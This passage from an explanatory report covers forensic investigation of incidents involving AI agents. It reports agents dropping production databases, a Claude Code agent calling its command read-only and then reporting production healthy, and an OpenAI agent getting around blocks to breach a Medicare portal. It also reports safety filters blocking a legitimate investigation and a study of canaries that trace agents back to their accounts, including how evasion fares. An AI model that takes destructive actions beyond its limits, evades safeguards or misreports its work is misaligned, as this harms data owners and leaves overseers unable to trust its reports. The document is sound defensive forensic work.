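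Because the Replit agent worked through database commands, an audit log could have recorded the destructive statement, the login and the time. The freeze would also have suited a fixed rule that raises an alert on any change to the database's structure. The alert would have arrived after the damage, though, and the log would have survived only if it was stored somewhere the deletion didn't reach. No log has been published, so the details come from what the customer, the company and the agent said.

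The case involving Claude Opus 5 has a clearer technical cause. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July 2026. A developer had given the agent access to a production PostgreSQL database hosted by Supabase, and the agent was repairing the database's structure using the tool Prisma. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and can rebuild the structure in a disposable "shadow" database to do so. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

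Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post from Prisma, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Madden blames database tools more than agents and promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. Prisma has a commercial interest in that argument, but the explanation of the mechanism is credible because Madden admits a serious hazard in the company's earlier product.

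An investigator who searched the database's records for `migrate diff` would find nothing, because that command ran on the developer's side and PostgreSQL received only the SQL that Prisma produced. pgAudit would have recorded the drop of every table if its policy included the `DDL` class, which covers changes to structure. The policy shown earlier for `assistant-svc` covers only `read` and `write`, so it would not have recorded the drop. PostgreSQL's ordinary log would not have recorded it by default either, because `log_statement` defaults to `none` and the command raised no error to log.

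In PostgreSQL, a schema can also mean a named group of tables. A tool can drop the whole group with one `DROP SCHEMA` command that may not name any of the tables, so a text search for `customers` could miss the deletion. An investigator would also need to search for `DROP SCHEMA`.

Most public information about the Opus 5 case comes from the developer, who posted about it on Reddit and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The date is unclear, because one report in the AI Incident Database places the incident in early August, but Madden described what appears to be the same case on 30 July. A log entry for the drop would show when it happened and which login ran it, but not why the agent chose that address.

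### Reconstructing a wipe from what remained

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an earlier, separate loss caused by the same Prisma command. Wisp, which makes blogging software, learned of it when a returning user got a brand-new account. The company searched its application logs for a mass deletion and found none. It then examined PostgreSQL's system catalog and table counters:

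| Evidence | What Wisp found | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the `User` table | Three, all created after the wipe | Every older account had disappeared |
| `_prisma_migrations`, Prisma's list of changes it has applied | Table missing | A command dropped tables, since deleting rows would have left this one in place |
| `reltuples`, PostgreSQL's estimate of each table's row count | −1 for every important table | PostgreSQL had not yet measured these tables |
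| `n_tup_del`, the number of rows deleted from each table | Near zero | Nobody had deleted many rows from the current tables |
| Tables that Prisma didn't manage | Intact, with months of data | The cause was probably a Prisma command |

The near-zero deletion counts don't confirm that no mass `DELETE` occurred, although Wisp treats them as if they do. The counters belonged to the new tables, and the old tables' counters had disappeared along with the old tables. `TRUNCATE`, which doesn't delete rows one by one, would probably leave the same values in both `reltuples` and `n_tup_del`. The missing migrations table is much stronger evidence.

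Next, Wisp ruled out its automated systems. Its deployment workflows contained only two Prisma commands, neither of which resets a database, and its cloud provider's audit logs showed no restore or maintenance at the time. A search for connection settings then found an old copy of the code on a developer's machine, including a file with the production database owner's credentials left over from earlier debugging. An agent working in that folder had used those credentials, so a database log would have attributed the wipe to the owner's login.

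Wisp found the missing evidence in the agent's own records. Claude Code had saved nearly 2,000 session transcripts on the machine, and Wisp searched them for destructive Prisma commands. One matching file, changed during the incident, contained the command that did the damage. It had run at 14:32:39 UTC, with production set as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. Just beforehand, the agent had written that it would make only read-only checks, and afterwards it reported that production was healthy. A monitor that relied on the agent's descriptions of its work would have missed the problem.

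Wisp was lucky to find the transcript, because its published search includes `migrate reset` and `migrate dev` but not `migrate diff`, the command that caused the damage. The transcript must have matched another phrase on the list. Searching by time or by the production database's address would have been a useful second check.

The database partly supports the transcript. The earliest new account dates from 14:33:51, 72 seconds after the command, which shows that the old data was gone by then but not exactly when it disappeared. This timestamp, the missing table and the pattern of surviving data make Wisp's explanation convincing, although the whole reconstruction comes from the company that suffered the loss. The transcript was a local file that somebody with access to the machine could have edited, although Wisp calls it immutable.

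### Which records survive

Wisp's surviving evidence was in places that a dropped table didn't affect. Deleting the volume, as in the PocketOS case, would destroy much more:

| Record | After an agent drops every business table | After somebody deletes the volume |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's counters for each table | Lost with the table | Lost |
| SQL Server's Query Store | Remains in the database | Lost |
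| PostgreSQL's log, stored with its data files | Remains | Lost |
| Oracle's `DBTOOLS$MCP_LOG`, in the agent's schema | Lost if the agent drops that table too | Lost |
| Audit log already copied elsewhere | Remains | Remains, but contains no record of the volume's deletion |
| Hosting provider's API log | Contains no record of the dropped tables | Remains and should record the deletion |

The protected log storage described earlier therefore helps against accidents as well as tampering. A company still needs the last two records, because neither covers both kinds of deletion.

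Recovery can also destroy evidence. Query Store's data is stored in the database it monitors, so restoring last night's backup over a damaged database erases anything Query Store recorded about the incident. Restoring the backup to a new database and keeping the damaged one preserves both the business data and the evidence.

### Outside agents: Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Wisp could search its own developer's machine, but a company attacked by an outside agent can see only its own side of the activity. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was in this position in July 2026. Its anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that reached some internal datasets and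 several credentials.

Hugging Face used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator analyzing an attack from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log private.

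Hugging Face learned from all this what the agent had done, but not whose it was. The company said in its disclosure that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Database logs might not have helped, since a query sent with one of the stolen credentials would appear under the name of the service that credential belonged to.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. It had separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation of its models, and the link emerged when the two companies' investigations were connected. This is stronger evidence than either company's account alone because the victim's events and OpenAI's records came from different systems.

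The Australian case began from the other end. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI learned of this from its own records, and then told the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the following timeline from documents released to parliament:

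| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the vulnerability exists |

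The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia was 6 p.m. on 18 June UTC.

The delay also put the evidence at risk. If the portal's logs were kept for 90 days, Services Australia would have had about a week left to save them when the email arrived, and two days left when its staff confirmed the vulnerability. Query Store's default 30-day retention period would have ended in July. Staff could also have confirmed the vulnerability without finding the agent's requests in a log.

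According to OpenAI's email, the model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. These actions don't require SQL, so a complete database audit log could contain none of them. Any database queries the agent triggered through the portal would probably appear under the portal's own login. The web server's and operating system's logs would be more useful.

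The agent's failed attempts may have left records as well. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had met blocks and found a way around them. He also said the investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

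OpenAI said its own review found no evidence of access to patient records. The defence minister, Richard Marles, gave a separate reason to believe this when he said the portal held combined statistics rather than individual claims or medical histories. But no public log from the portal confirms exactly what the agent read.

### Linking an outside agent to an account

The victim's records in these cases show actions, and the model company's records show conversations, but nothing connects the two. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect them. Their protocol uses a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the victim's side places where the agent will read it:

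1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the canary and notes when the agent reads it.
2. It sends the canary and a short time window to companies that host language models.
3. Each company searches the model inputs it logged in that window and identifies the matching sessions and accounts.
4. The company reviews the matches, and can then warn or suspend the account holder or provide information through a legal process.

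In a database, the canary could be an invented customer with the reference code `CX-7Q4N-2291`. If an agent reads that row, the code may enter its model's input and therefore the model company's log. The invented customer could have its own table, so that object-level auditing records when somebody reads it. A read wouldn't prove an intrusion, because the database owner's agents might also sample the table while exploring.

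A string like this is a lexical canary, which the model company finds by exact search. Chocron and colleagues placed reference codes in conversations and random identifiers in test servers' responses, and they recovered every one that reached the model. Summarization and other ordinary processing can remove the string before then, and a person who wants to hide an agent can remove it by rewriting everything the agent reads.

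For that situation, the researchers use semantic canaries, which are properties such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. Any one property appears in many innocent sessions, so the authorised body secretly picks *k* properties and the model company looks for sessions that contain at least *m* of them. The researchers tested this on web pages, conversations and an agent attempting practice hacking exercises. With *k* = 5, they set *m* to 4 for pages and exercises and 3 for conversations. The last column below applies their false-match rates to 10,000 unrelated sessions in the search window.

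| Content | Found, unaltered | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False-match rate | False matches in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

These rates would help narrow a search but couldn't justify suspending an account without further evidence. A stricter rule, requiring six of the nine properties in a conversation, reduced the false-match rate to 0.20%, or 20 sessions in 10,000, but the search found only 79.0% of the marked conversations.

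Evasion has drawbacks for the person running the agent. An operator who knows the list of possible properties could discard any input that contains too many of them, but in the tests this would also discard 43–84% of unmarked inputs. In a separate test with lexical canaries, the agent solved 46% of the exercises normally and only 9% when a filter removed anything that looked like a canary.

The tests do not closely match a real investigation. The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent used a small model, and its false-match rate comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text and may have inflated the detection rates.

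The protocol also requires the agent to use a model hosted by another company, so it does not cover somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. The host must keep logs linked to accounts and search them honestly. The content must also reach the model, which may not happen if the agent writes a program that copies 50,000 customers, including the invented one, straight to a file.

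When these conditions hold, the narrow time window could make searches much smaller. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of its own data for incidents like the Australian one, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. If a victim supplied a string and a time, such a search would only need to cover the sessions active in a few minutes. But somebody has to notice the agent first, and in the Medicare case the Australian government learned of it from OpenAI.
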